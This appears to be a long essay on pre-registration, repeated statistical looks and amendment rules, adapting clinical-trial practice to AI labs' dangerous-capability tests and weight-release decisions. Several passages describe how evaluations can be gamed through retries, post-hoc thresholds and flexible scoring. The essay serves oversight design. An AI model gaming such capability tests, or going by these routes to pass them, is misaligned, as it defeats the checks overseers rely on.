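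Researchers still rarely explain why the outcomes they publish differ from the ones they registered. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* compares 466 publications with their registry entries. The primary outcomes did not match at all in 124 of them and matched only in part in another 98. Only four publications gave a specific reason, such as delays during the Covid-19 pandemic.

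### What happened when somebody complained

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether the system would correct itself. In late 2015 the Oxford-based team checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They compared each paper with the plan as it stood before the trial began, using the registry's archive when no protocol was available. Whenever a paper departed from the plan without saying so, they sent the journal a short letter for publication.

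They found that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a letter. A single missing secondary outcome was enough to require one, so this figure makes the reporting look worse than it was. The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. On average, each paper also included 5.4 new outcomes not identified as new.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters needed | Letters published |
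|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The two journals that rejected every letter had the best record on primary outcomes, and the two that accepted every letter had the worst, though on very few trials. A journal's willingness to publish criticism was evidently a poor guide to how closely its papers matched the trials' plans. The *New England Journal* also made its papers easier to check, since a pre-trial protocol was public for 19 of the 22. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter, by which time many readers would have stopped paying attention to the paper.

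All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, but not all their editors felt bound by it. The *New England Journal* denied ever having required authors to comply, and said that any interested reader could compare a paper with its plan. Goldacre and colleagues found that this took between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* considered errors in a registry entry more a matter for the people who run the registry. Both journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although they had published unplanned ones. The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification matters but "is not an altar at which to worship", and that some planned outcomes turn out to be poor ones. That is true, but CONSORT already allows such changes if authors disclose them.

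In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed replies from the trial researchers, who responded to 20 of the 23 published letters. Some objected that trials are hard work, that other problems matter more, or that the changes had not affected the main conclusion. Others asked readers to trust that they had not meant to manipulate anything.

Goldacre and colleagues gave too little credit to a defence from the PATHWAY-2 team, which tested drugs for stubborn high blood pressure. The team replied that it had fixed its outcomes before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. If so, it could not have picked the outcomes to suit the results, even though the trial was already under way. But an outsider can't easily verify who had seen what. The trial's February and July 2015 registry entries also listed different sets of outcomes, and neither matched the protocol dated June.

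The auditors admitted the two errors they know of among the 756 discrepancies they recorded. They also added two outcomes to their own study after writing its protocol, and identified them as additions in the paper.

### Whether registration changed the results

If researchers had been choosing flattering outcomes, registration should have made good results rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found such a decline in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

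None of the earlier teams had registered before publishing, and all the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If those teams had been free to pick their main outcome after the trial ended, 12 to 14 of the 25 could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

This is suggestive, but registration was not the only change around 2000. By then the institute was taking part in nearly 80% of its large trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later drugs were not being tested against stronger alternatives.

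The kind of outcome that trials measured also changed, but this explains little of the fall. About half of the early trials measured something like blood pressure or artery width, which is easier to shift than the death rate. Even among trials that counted deaths or serious illness, the share showing a benefit fell from 7 of 14 early trials to 1 of 21 later ones, going by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list.

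Timing is a bigger problem. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its team had registered it before publication, a much weaker condition than registering it before the trial began. By their dates, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the registry opened, so many must have been under way before anyone could register them. Registration may still have discouraged teams from switching outcomes late, but it can't have committed those trials to their outcomes at the start. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim to have shown that registration caused the fall.

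Other evidence from medicine is mixed. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which registration requirements reduced the bias towards a sponsor's drug, and an unpublished study in which they did not change how results clustered around the significance threshold.

Some psychology journals offer a format called the registered report. Before anyone knows the results, reviewers assess the plan and the journal commits to publishing the study. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

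Studies were not randomly assigned to the two formats. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis, for instance to check somebody else's surprising finding, and that alone would produce more negative results. Scheel and colleagues suggest only that less selective publication, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the gap. The format also prevents researchers from changing the question and journals from rejecting a dull answer. The 52-point gap is therefore weak evidence of what a researcher's plan would achieve if the journal could still reject dull results.

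Brodeur and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the plan itself. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 economics articles reporting randomized trials, published in 15 leading journals from 2018 to 2021. P-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until something becomes significant, produces too many results just above the threshold for significance and too few just below it. Journals that prefer significant results can produce the same pattern, and the method cannot separate the two causes.

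Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registering a trial before it ended reduced the clustering around the usual 5% threshold on its own. The main economics registry requires only a bare outline, and just 44 of the 83 articles on these registered trials had a pre-analysis plan, a fuller document that sets out which hypotheses the researchers will test and how. Articles with such a plan did show less clustering.

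Careful researchers may be more likely to write a detailed plan, in which case their care, rather than the plan, would explain the better results. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the pattern might not hold if journals made plans compulsory, since people would then write them to satisfy the requirement. They also describe their own study as exploratory because they cannot prove that they posted their plan before they began the analysis; a plan's posting date does not show what its writers already knew.

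### What made registration effective

A plan can constrain people only if it is specific. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* lists 76 trials with a major change, and in 32 of them the change concerned when the team measured the outcome. Nobody could have detected those 32 changes if the teams had registered "blood pressure" without saying when they would measure it. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* classes 26% of 413 trials as having changed their primary outcome, and another 13% as having registered one too vaguely for anyone to tell. Because vague registration can hide a change, an auditor should count it as a failure rather than as missing data. Many of the labs' release conditions are also too vague to check.

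The archive of past versions matters because without it a team could edit its plan to match its results. The archive works only if one plan is authoritative. PATHWAY-2 had several registry entries and a protocol, so its investigators could cite more than one set of outcomes to defend themselves. Meta has renamed and revised its framework, which creates a similar problem.

Somebody also has to compare the published papers with the registered plans. Both were public for years, yet outcome switching stayed common in the most widely read medical journals. The work is dull and takes hours for each trial, and the Oxford team had to do it as volunteers. Journals could have done it before publication, when it would have helped most.

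Penalties seem to help, though the evidence is limited. *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* reports that the primary outcome had changed in 34% of articles (13 of 38) in journals that required registration and 58% (19 of 33) in journals that did not. Stricter journals may attract more careful authors, and with so few articles the difference is only just statistically significant.

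Journals could refuse a paper whose authors had not registered their trial, but they rarely did anything about authors who registered one outcome and reported another. In the 2009 comparison, 28% of trials were unregistered. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, published ten years later, found that fewer than 1% were unregistered, but a third of the properly registered trials still had a changed outcome. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with what journals penalised. A lab that had to publish a release rule but faced no consequence for ignoring it would probably behave as these trial authors did.

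### Where the comparison with labs breaks down

Medicine produces thousands of trials, so researchers can estimate how often teams switch outcomes and whether the switches tend to go in one direction. A lab makes only a handful of release decisions. Suppose a lab published the weights of three of its last four models before it adopted a rule, and of none of the next four. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in seven. Outsiders therefore can't use statistics like Kaplan and Irvin's to tell whether the rule changed anything. They have to judge each decision against the rule's wording, so the wording must settle the case on its own. But checking one decision against a page of conditions takes far less work than auditing 67 trials.

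Labs also have more freedom than clinical trial teams in choosing what to measure. Trial teams pick their own outcomes too, but everyone understands what a death or a stroke is, and a team that avoided counting them would look odd. There is no such agreement about how to measure a model's danger, and small choices can reverse the answer. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog, gives an example from research on predicting how far social media posts spread. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts are, but a model that predicts how many times each post will be shared explains only about 35% of the variation.

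Vaccaro demonstrated the same problem with language models by running 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, the instructions, the question and the treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have selected three models that all showed the effect and presented them as confirmation. In medicine, this kind of search is limited because another version of a trial takes years and a great deal of money, but another version of a test on a model can take seconds and cost pennies.

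A lab can randomize people to use a model or not, as Hong and colleagues did in their biology trial, and register that study like any other. But it can't randomize the release decision itself, because it can't both publish a model's weights and withhold them, and then compare the harm. Registration can therefore show whether a lab followed its rule without showing whether the rule was a good one.

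The most serious difference is that a lab often knows its model's results before it specifies which results would change its policy. In a well-run trial, nobody knows who is taking which drug until the end, so even a plan written late can be honest. A lab sees its model's scores throughout training. Meta, for example, presumably knew about Muse Spark's early biology warnings when it published its revised framework the day before the launch. This resembles registering a trial after its results have come in, and the 2009 comparison did not count late registration as adequate.

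A lab can reduce this problem by writing rules only for models it has not begun to train, and by having outsiders set tests it has never seen. Neither step removes the problem completely, because a lab that knows how its last model scored can guess how the next one will do and choose a threshold it expects to be convenient.

### Proposals to register AI experiments

Several researchers want AI experiments to be registered in some form. *Reproducibility* (2025) calls for publishers to make registration mandatory, and notes that the venues where AI researchers publish do not require it. Vaccaro's proposal is the most useful for a release rule because it directly addresses what the researchers already know. Its template asks for the exact model version, the full prompts, the number of retries and how refusals are handled. It also asks researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot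 tests, on which models, and whether the early results influenced the hypothesis.

For a lab, that last requirement would mean listing every dangerous-capability test run on the model and its close relatives before the rule took effect. The lab could still choose a convenient threshold, but outsiders could see that it knew the scores when it chose.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a step-by-step procedure for AI evaluations in general. Evaluators set their goals, design the tests, write a plan and register it before they start, then document any departures from it. The paper argues convincingly that this is needed. In the reports they publish with their models, leading developers explain very little about why they chose the tests they report, or whether they ran others and left them out, so readers can't tell whether the scores are representative or just flattering.

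Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to return to an earlier stage and revise the plan, which is sensible for a small team still learning what to measure. The same allowance would be too loose for a test that decides a release, because a lab could keep revising the plan until the model passed. The specimen rule is stricter and forbids amendments that affect a model already under test.

A lab could register a weak test, follow its plan exactly and still publish something dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that they have considered all the serious threats, that their practice tasks resemble the dangerous ones, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. If the registry entry included these assumptions, critics could at least object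 before the decision.

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* describes a registry tied to a journal that would accept negative results, but concludes that its drawbacks probably outweigh its benefits because good reviewers are scarce, much of the work is private, and researchers may not bother to write up failures. A public list of experiments could also point people towards dangerous research, either by including it or by leaving a conspicuous gap.

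These objections are weaker for release decisions. Labs make few such decisions, so reviewing them would be manageable, and labs already write long reports on their flagship models. Revealing too much is a real danger in biology, but a lab could publish the measure, the threshold and the dates while depositing the test questions privately with its outside testers.

The same post raises the concern that if researchers register a study and then publish nothing, their silence may reveal something. In medicine, that is one of the main benefits of a registry. The malaria study found no published results of any kind for 162 of 544 registered trials, and nobody could have counted these without the registry entries. If a lab had to open an entry before testing a new model, any test it never reported would also leave a record.

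## Repeated looks at the evidence and when to stop

A lab whose model fails its test can try again a month later and publish as soon as one attempt passes. Statisticians have warned about this kind of repeated checking since at least the 1940s.

### Why repeated checks mislead

Suppose a drug does nothing, and its investigators use the usual 5% threshold for significance. If they test once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of a false positive. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much that chance grows if investigators also test along the way and stop at the first significant result. It is about 14% with five equally spaced looks at the data, and 19% with ten. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, a lecture from a University of Washington course on clinical trials, gives 25% for twenty looks. The chance approaches 100% as the number of looks increases without limit.

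These figures would be higher if consecutive looks did not share most of their data. Five independent tests would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive, and ten would give 40%, as in the blood-pressure example. Labs should worry more about the higher figures because they can often collect completely new data for each attempt.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial of a useless treatment. When each group had 143 patients, 45 in one group and 29 in the other had done well, a significant difference (p = 0.042). By the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were so much larger that it was no longer significant (p = 0.212).

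Researchers who check for significance before deciding whether to collect more data need not be dishonest. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing so. It also quotes the lead author of a well-known study of "power posing", who later disavowed its conclusion. Her team tested about 25 people, then 10 more, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way. She wrote that this had seemed at the time like a way to save money.

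### Boundaries for planned looks

The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at every look. In the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, Gluud and Thorlund describe how McPherson's two-page note made this accessible to doctors. He showed that investigators who plan ten looks can keep the overall error rate at 5% by using a threshold of 1.07% each time.

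Later statisticians expressed such thresholds as z-scores, the observed difference divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5% level requires a z-score of 1.96. Pocock proposed using the same boundary, higher than 1.96, at every look. O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls in proportion to 1/√i, where i is the number of the look. Both boundaries below keep the overall error rate at 5% across five equally spaced looks.

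| Look | Pocock: z-score needed | Equivalent p-value | O'Brien-Fleming: z-score needed | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 0.016 | 4.562 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.413 | 0.016 | 3.226 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 0.016 | 2.634 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 0.016 | 2.281 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.413 | 0.016 | 2.040 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end needs a much stronger result than it would have without the earlier looks. In one example from SISCER, a trial with no early looks needs 165 patients per group. With four looks, it needs 168 under an O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary and 195 under a Pocock type. Pocock later recommended against his own procedure.

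Both methods require investigators to fix the number and spacing of the looks in advance. In 1983 Lan and DeMets introduced a method that avoids this requirement. Investigators choose a function that determines how much of the overall false-positive rate they may use by the time they have collected a given fraction of the data. At each look, they set the boundary so that the total chance of a false positive up to that point equals the amount the function allows.

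SISCER works through a trial that will end after 200 deaths, with a 2.5% limit on the chance of wrongly declaring a benefit. If the first look comes after 58 deaths, or 29% of the data, an O'Brien-Fleming type of function allows only a 0.003% chance of this error, so the z-score must reach 4.00. After 110 deaths, the total chance allowed rises to 0.25% and the required z-score falls to 2.81. At the end, the full 2.5% is available and the required z-score is 1.97.

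The investigators could have looked after 70 deaths instead of 58, as long as they did not choose that time because the results were starting to look good. The calculation assumes that the timing of the looks does not depend on the data. A lab that sees its model's scores every day and chooses when to call a review would violate this assumption.

### Evidence that stays valid whenever one stops

A newer method allows people to stop for any reason. It uses e-values, which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines as statistics that are never negative and average at most one if the hypothesis under test is true. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after betting £1 against the hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. The more money the gambler has, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis.

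If the gambler reinvests everything after each observation and has E_t after t of them, Ville's inequality states that, when the hypothesis is true,

P(E_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) puts it, the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is no more than 50%. With α = 0.05, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 5%, however often the gambler checks.

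Suppose a lab's testers want to rule out that a model can solve half or more of a large set of hacking tasks. They start with £1, draw tasks at random, and bet that the model will fail each one. They multiply their money by 1.5 when it fails and by 0.5 when it succeeds. If the model can solve exactly half the tasks, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. If it can solve more, they lose money on average.

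The model solves one of the first ten tasks, which leaves the testers with £19.20 (1.5⁹ × 0.5), just short of £20. It fails the eleventh, which brings them to £28.80. They can now stop and reject the hypothesis, even though they never planned to use eleven tasks, and the chance of rejecting it wrongly is at most 5%. The multipliers are likelihood ratios comparing a model that can solve a quarter of the tasks with one that can solve half.

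This freedom makes the test harder to pass. If the testers had committed to eleven tasks, the model could have solved two of them and still passed at the 5% level. Under the betting method, two solved tasks would have left them with £9.60, which is not enough to pass. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes a compromise in which people who commit to a maximum number of observations can use a threshold below 1/α. They can stop before the maximum, but they may lose the guarantee if they continue past it.

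*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies related methods to deciding when a developer has tested enough. The procedure puts an upper limit on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. The developer can check this limit after every test and deploy the system once the limit is low enough. On records of real coding agents, the procedure gave tighter limits than a standard method that does not account for repeated checks.

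The guarantee depends on knowing what people will ask the system to do. For a hosted model, a lab can estimate this from past requests. Once the weights are public, attackers can change both the requests and the model, so the procedure is much better suited to closed releases.

### What a monitoring committee does

In a large trial, usually only a data monitoring committee, not the people running the trial, sees the results as they accumulate. According to SISCER, the committee typically has three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, and meets once or twice a year. It reviews recruitment, data quality, side effects and the outcomes in each group.

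The committee can recommend stopping the trial because the treatment clearly works, because it seems to do harm, or because the trial has little chance of showing anything. The sponsor decides whether to stop, though sponsors almost always accept the committee's advice. Ciolino and colleagues add that the committee should generally treat the statistical boundaries as guidelines, since it has to consider the trial as a whole.

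A trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat shows how a committee can go wrong. Many doctors were already convinced that the drugs saved lives. In September 1988 the committee saw that 19 of 571 patients in one group had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 576 in the other. It had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and decided to continue the trial whichever it was. Seven months later, after 35 such events in one group and 13 in the other, the committee asked and learned that the group with 35 was taking the drugs. The z-score for harm was 3.22, past the boundary of 2.97, and the trial dropped two of the three drugs.

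SISCER concludes that committees should know which group is which, because members who don't know rely on what they already believe. A committee advising a lab would likewise need to see the full scores, with the models named, before the lab's executives decide what they want.

A lab might reasonably want to keep the final decision, as a sponsor does. Publishing a model that has not passed can increase the chance of releasing a dangerous one, but withholding a model that has passed can't. A sensible compromise would let the lab overrule the committee only to withhold a model, and require it to publish the advice with its reasons, so that it couldn't quietly use this freedom to protect its sales.

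### Early results tend to flatter

A trial that stops early tends to overestimate the treatment's benefit, even when the stop was properly planned. Results fluctuate most while there is little data, so a trial is most likely to cross its stopping boundary when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that did not. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if the other trials showed that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. The exaggeration was greatest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Having a formal stopping rule made no significant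 difference to the exaggeration once the researchers adjusted for the number of events.

Several statisticians objected in letters to the journal, published as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) pointed out that trials stop early because their results are good, so comparing them with the rest is bound to show a difference. Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that the proper remedy is to average all the trials of a question. Bassler's team replied that the stopped trials still appeared to overstate the benefit when compared with all trials, including the stopped ones, though the ratio was then less extreme, at 0.85.

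Later work supports part of the criticism. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early for reasons of futility* cites Schou and Marschner's finding that trials which could have stopped early but continued tend to understate the benefit, often by 10–20%. Comparing stopped trials only with these therefore makes the stopped trials look worse than they are. Averaging both kinds of trial together gives an almost unbiased estimate.

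The critics are right about averages over many trials, but a lab decides on one model at a time and can't wait for others to average its result with theirs. If it releases a model at the first favourable look, the score probably somewhat understates the model's danger. The lab could require a minimum amount of testing before the first look, and lower its estimate of the model's safety to correct for stopping early, as Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming recommended for trials.

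### Whether the stopping rule affects the evidence

All these corrections assume that it matters why somebody stopped collecting data, which many statisticians and philosophers deny. Suppose a model attempts twelve hacking tasks and solves three, and the testers want to know whether it can solve half. The same results give different p-values depending on when the testers planned to stop. If they planned to use twelve tasks, the p-value is 299/4,096, or 0.073, which is not significant. If they planned to continue until the model had solved three tasks, the p-value is 67/2,048, or 0.033, which is significant.

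According to the likelihood principle, data bear on a hypothesis only through how probable the hypothesis makes them compared with rival hypotheses. Here the results are 4.8 times as probable from a model that can solve a quarter of the tasks as from one that can solve half, whichever plan the testers had, so under this principle the evidence in the two cases is identical. Edwards, Lindman and Savage argued in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963) that the stopping rule is therefore irrelevant to what the data show. It seems odd that the testers' private intentions should change what the results show about the model.

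Error statisticians, such as the philosopher Deborah Mayo, disagree. They hold that a result supports a claim only if the method would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. A researcher who keeps collecting data until the result is significant will eventually report an effect whether or not there is one. Error statisticians therefore treat the stopping rule as part of how the evidence was produced, because it affects how easily the researcher could have been wrong.

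This raises the worry that someone who chose when to stop could lead a Bayesian, who ignores the stopping rule, to any conclusion. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996) that this cannot happen under the usual rules of probability. The conservation of expected evidence, described earlier, means that no experiment can be certain to raise a Bayesian's belief.

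The example lab needed evidence that favoured safety by about 21 to 1. If the lab has the probabilities right, Ville's inequality limits a dangerous model's chance of ever producing such evidence to about 1 in 21, even if the lab tests it forever.

Kadane and colleagues also found that this protection depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Some priors break this rule, such as one spread evenly over an infinite list of values. A Bayesian with such a prior can be led to a foregone conclusion, and may even do better to pay not to see free evidence. Ramdas and colleagues note a more practical problem. Many Bayesian tests use convenient default priors that don't represent anyone's beliefs, and repeated looks can make those tests misleading too.

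A lab can write a good rule without settling this dispute. Both sides should want a complete record, because the likelihood principle applies to all the data, and a lab that reports one pass and hides four failures has left some out. Limits on error rates are also useful because outsiders can check them without sharing the lab's initial opinion of how dangerous the model is.

### Five attempts at one test

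Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a test. If the lab makes five independent attempts and needs only one pass, the chance that the model passes at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. To keep that chance at 10%, the lab would have to make the test strict enough that a dangerous model passes each attempt only 2.1% of the time.

Knowing about earlier failures can reverse the conclusion drawn from a pass. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time and a dangerous model passes 10% of the time. A pass on a single attempt is 9.5 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If outsiders know only that the model passed at least once in five attempts, the ratio falls to about 2.4. But if they know that it failed four times and then passed, that sequence is about 11,000 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

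Real attempts are rarely independent, so a simple repeat is less likely to produce a lucky pass than an independent attempt would be. But a lab can create fresh chances by changing the testers, the prompts or the scoring. Even the specimen rule, which allows one repeat and combines both sets of results, can raise the chance of a wrong pass from 2.5% to as much as about 4%, unless the testers replace the usual critical value of 1.96 with 2.178, Pocock's boundary for two looks.

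E-values don't remove the problem either, because their guarantee covers only one continuous series of bets. The guarantee fails if a gambler loses most of the first £1, starts again with another £1 and reports only the second account.

### Which attempts to log

An attempt should count as soon as anybody could learn the score. The log should therefore include:

- official tests, private rehearsals and tests by outside contractors
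- tests of earlier versions and of other models built on the same base
- runs that somebody stopped early or discarded because of a fault, with the reason and whether that person had seen the score
- repeats with different prompts, tools, time limits or scoring

The log should give the date, the exact versions of the model and the test, and the result for each test run. Labs test their models constantly during training, so writing a report on each run would be impractical. But software can record the runs automatically, and the lab needs to explain only those that used the release test or a close variant of it.

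Small differences between runs can change the answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tests how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. The paper identifies 29 such choices and describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

A lab may also repair a model after it fails, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data and training it again. The lab should be able to retest the model, but on different questions, since the repair may have fixed only its answers to the original ones. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a content-generation system, was stricter than most. It fixed the test data, scoring and stopping criteria in advance, limited the number of changes to the system, and kept every failed attempt. Once the researchers had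 seen the test data, they could not use it to improve the system and then present it as independent evidence.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered those criteria beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. A release rule should also include the number of attempts, because readers need it to judge how much a pass is worth.

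### Why opening needs a stricter boundary

Trials often demand less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and other drugs planned looks at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. A z-score of about 2.4 at any look would suggest stopping for harm, while the threshold for benefit was 4.33 at the first look, 2.96 at the second and 2.36 at the third. The investigators explained that they were not trying to prove definitively that the drugs were harmful. Similarly, in a trial of heart-rhythm drugs, the committee allowed a 5% error rate for harm and 2.5% for benefit after the first drugs proved deadly.

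For a lab, publishing a model corresponds to declaring a benefit. The consequences of the two mistakes already justify a stricter test for publishing, and repeated reviews strengthen the case because even one wrong publication is permanent. If ten successive models are dangerous and each has a 2.5% chance of passing review, the lab has a 22% chance of publishing at least one of them. To keep that chance at 5%, the lab would have to limit each dangerous model's chance of passing to about 0.5%.

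A lab with no planned last review could allow a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a model in the first year and halve that each year, so the total would never exceed 5%. But within a few years hardly any model could pass. Setting a new 5% limit every five years would be more practical, provided the lab published this plan in advance and acknowledged that the total risk keeps growing.

Tests are also better at showing danger than safety, as Krueger told Canadian legislators. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one e-value to show that a system has a serious weakness and another to show that it has passed the audit. The method sometimes reaches a conclusion after only 20 observations. But unless the auditor is good enough to find any weakness that exists, a pass shows only that this auditor's approach would not have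 found one, whereas a model with public weights has to withstand every attacker who downloads it.

A looser boundary for closing will produce more false alarms, and a lab that prefers to stay closed for commercial reasons could keep testing until it finds one. The log should therefore also cover tests for harm, and the rule should limit how many of these tests can count towards a decision to close.

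### When to hold reviews

It is best to schedule publication decisions by calendar date. The lab can't choose the dates to suit its results, the testers can prepare, and the lab has to test its newest model even if it would rather not release it. The main drawback is that a model finished just after one review may have to wait months for the next.

Tying reviews to model launches would avoid that delay, but it would put the testers under the most pressure when the lab is in the greatest hurry. It would also let the lab choose when reviews happen. A lab that used a powerful model internally for months without launching it would face no review during that time, even though someone could steal the weights.

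Outside events can change the right answer at any time, and Commey would reopen a decision in response to foreign releases and falling costs. But such events happen so often that a lab eager to publish could nearly always find one to justify another look. The rule could let events trigger an immediate pause in planned releases but not an early decision to publish. A lab with a review in September would then lose five months of benefit if a rival published an equally capable model in April. If somebody uses the lab's last model in a serious attack in April, however, the lab should not publish a stronger one in May just because its next review is not until September.

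The review dates should also be close enough together to keep up with other models. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, which suggests that much can change between reviews six months apart. Quarterly reviews would catch such changes sooner, but the lab would have to divide the same error budget among twice as many looks.

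## How a rule can be amended honestly

A lab that reviews its releases on fixed dates will eventually find that the rule itself is wrong. Anthropic discovered this within about a year. From September 2023, its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and said the delay had made them better. It had also replaced some of the tasks named in the policy with ones it thought stronger, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first.

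These breaches were trivial. But when people find a mistake in a rule that nobody may change, they can only break the rule or follow it despite the mistake. Outsiders, though, have no reason to rely on a rule that the lab may change whenever it likes.

### Why a good promise is hard to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best policy today may be one the policymaker will not want to keep tomorrow, even if nothing unexpected happens and the policymaker's aims stay the same. In one of their examples, a government wants to stop people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build on the flood plain anyway.

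A lab that promises to keep dangerous models closed gets much of the benefit early. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's employees joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. The hard part comes later, when a model fails its test and the lab has to hold it back.

Suppose a lab promises in January not to publish a model that fails, and gains 10 if people believe it (the numbers here are invented). In September a model fails, and publishing it anyway would gain the lab another 3. The lab already has the 10, so publishing looks best. But if people expect this in January, they won't believe the promise, and the lab will get only the 3. The lab would do better if it could bind itself to the promise, because people would then believe it and the lab would get the 10.

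Binding can also hurt the lab, since the rule may turn out to be foolish, perhaps because the test was faulty. Obeying it might then reduce the lab's payoff by 20. If the probability of this is q, binding is worth 10 − 20q on average, which is more than 3 only when q is below 35%. The case for discretion is therefore strongest where people understand the subject least, and AI labs are often in that position.

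An amendment procedure is meant to limit the harm from a foolish rule while keeping the lab's commitment credible. It has to be too slow and too public to help a lab that merely wants the gain from breaking its rule. Kydland and Prescott thought rules should be simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker departs from them, and hard to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new rules might take effect only two years after lawmakers pass them.

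### What happens to plans in practice

Researchers who pre-register their studies often depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked the 27 studies that the journal *Psychological Science* published with its pre-registration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation, nine disclosed none, and the rest disclosed some. Most of the deviations concerned the number of participants, the reasons for excluding people, or the statistical analysis.

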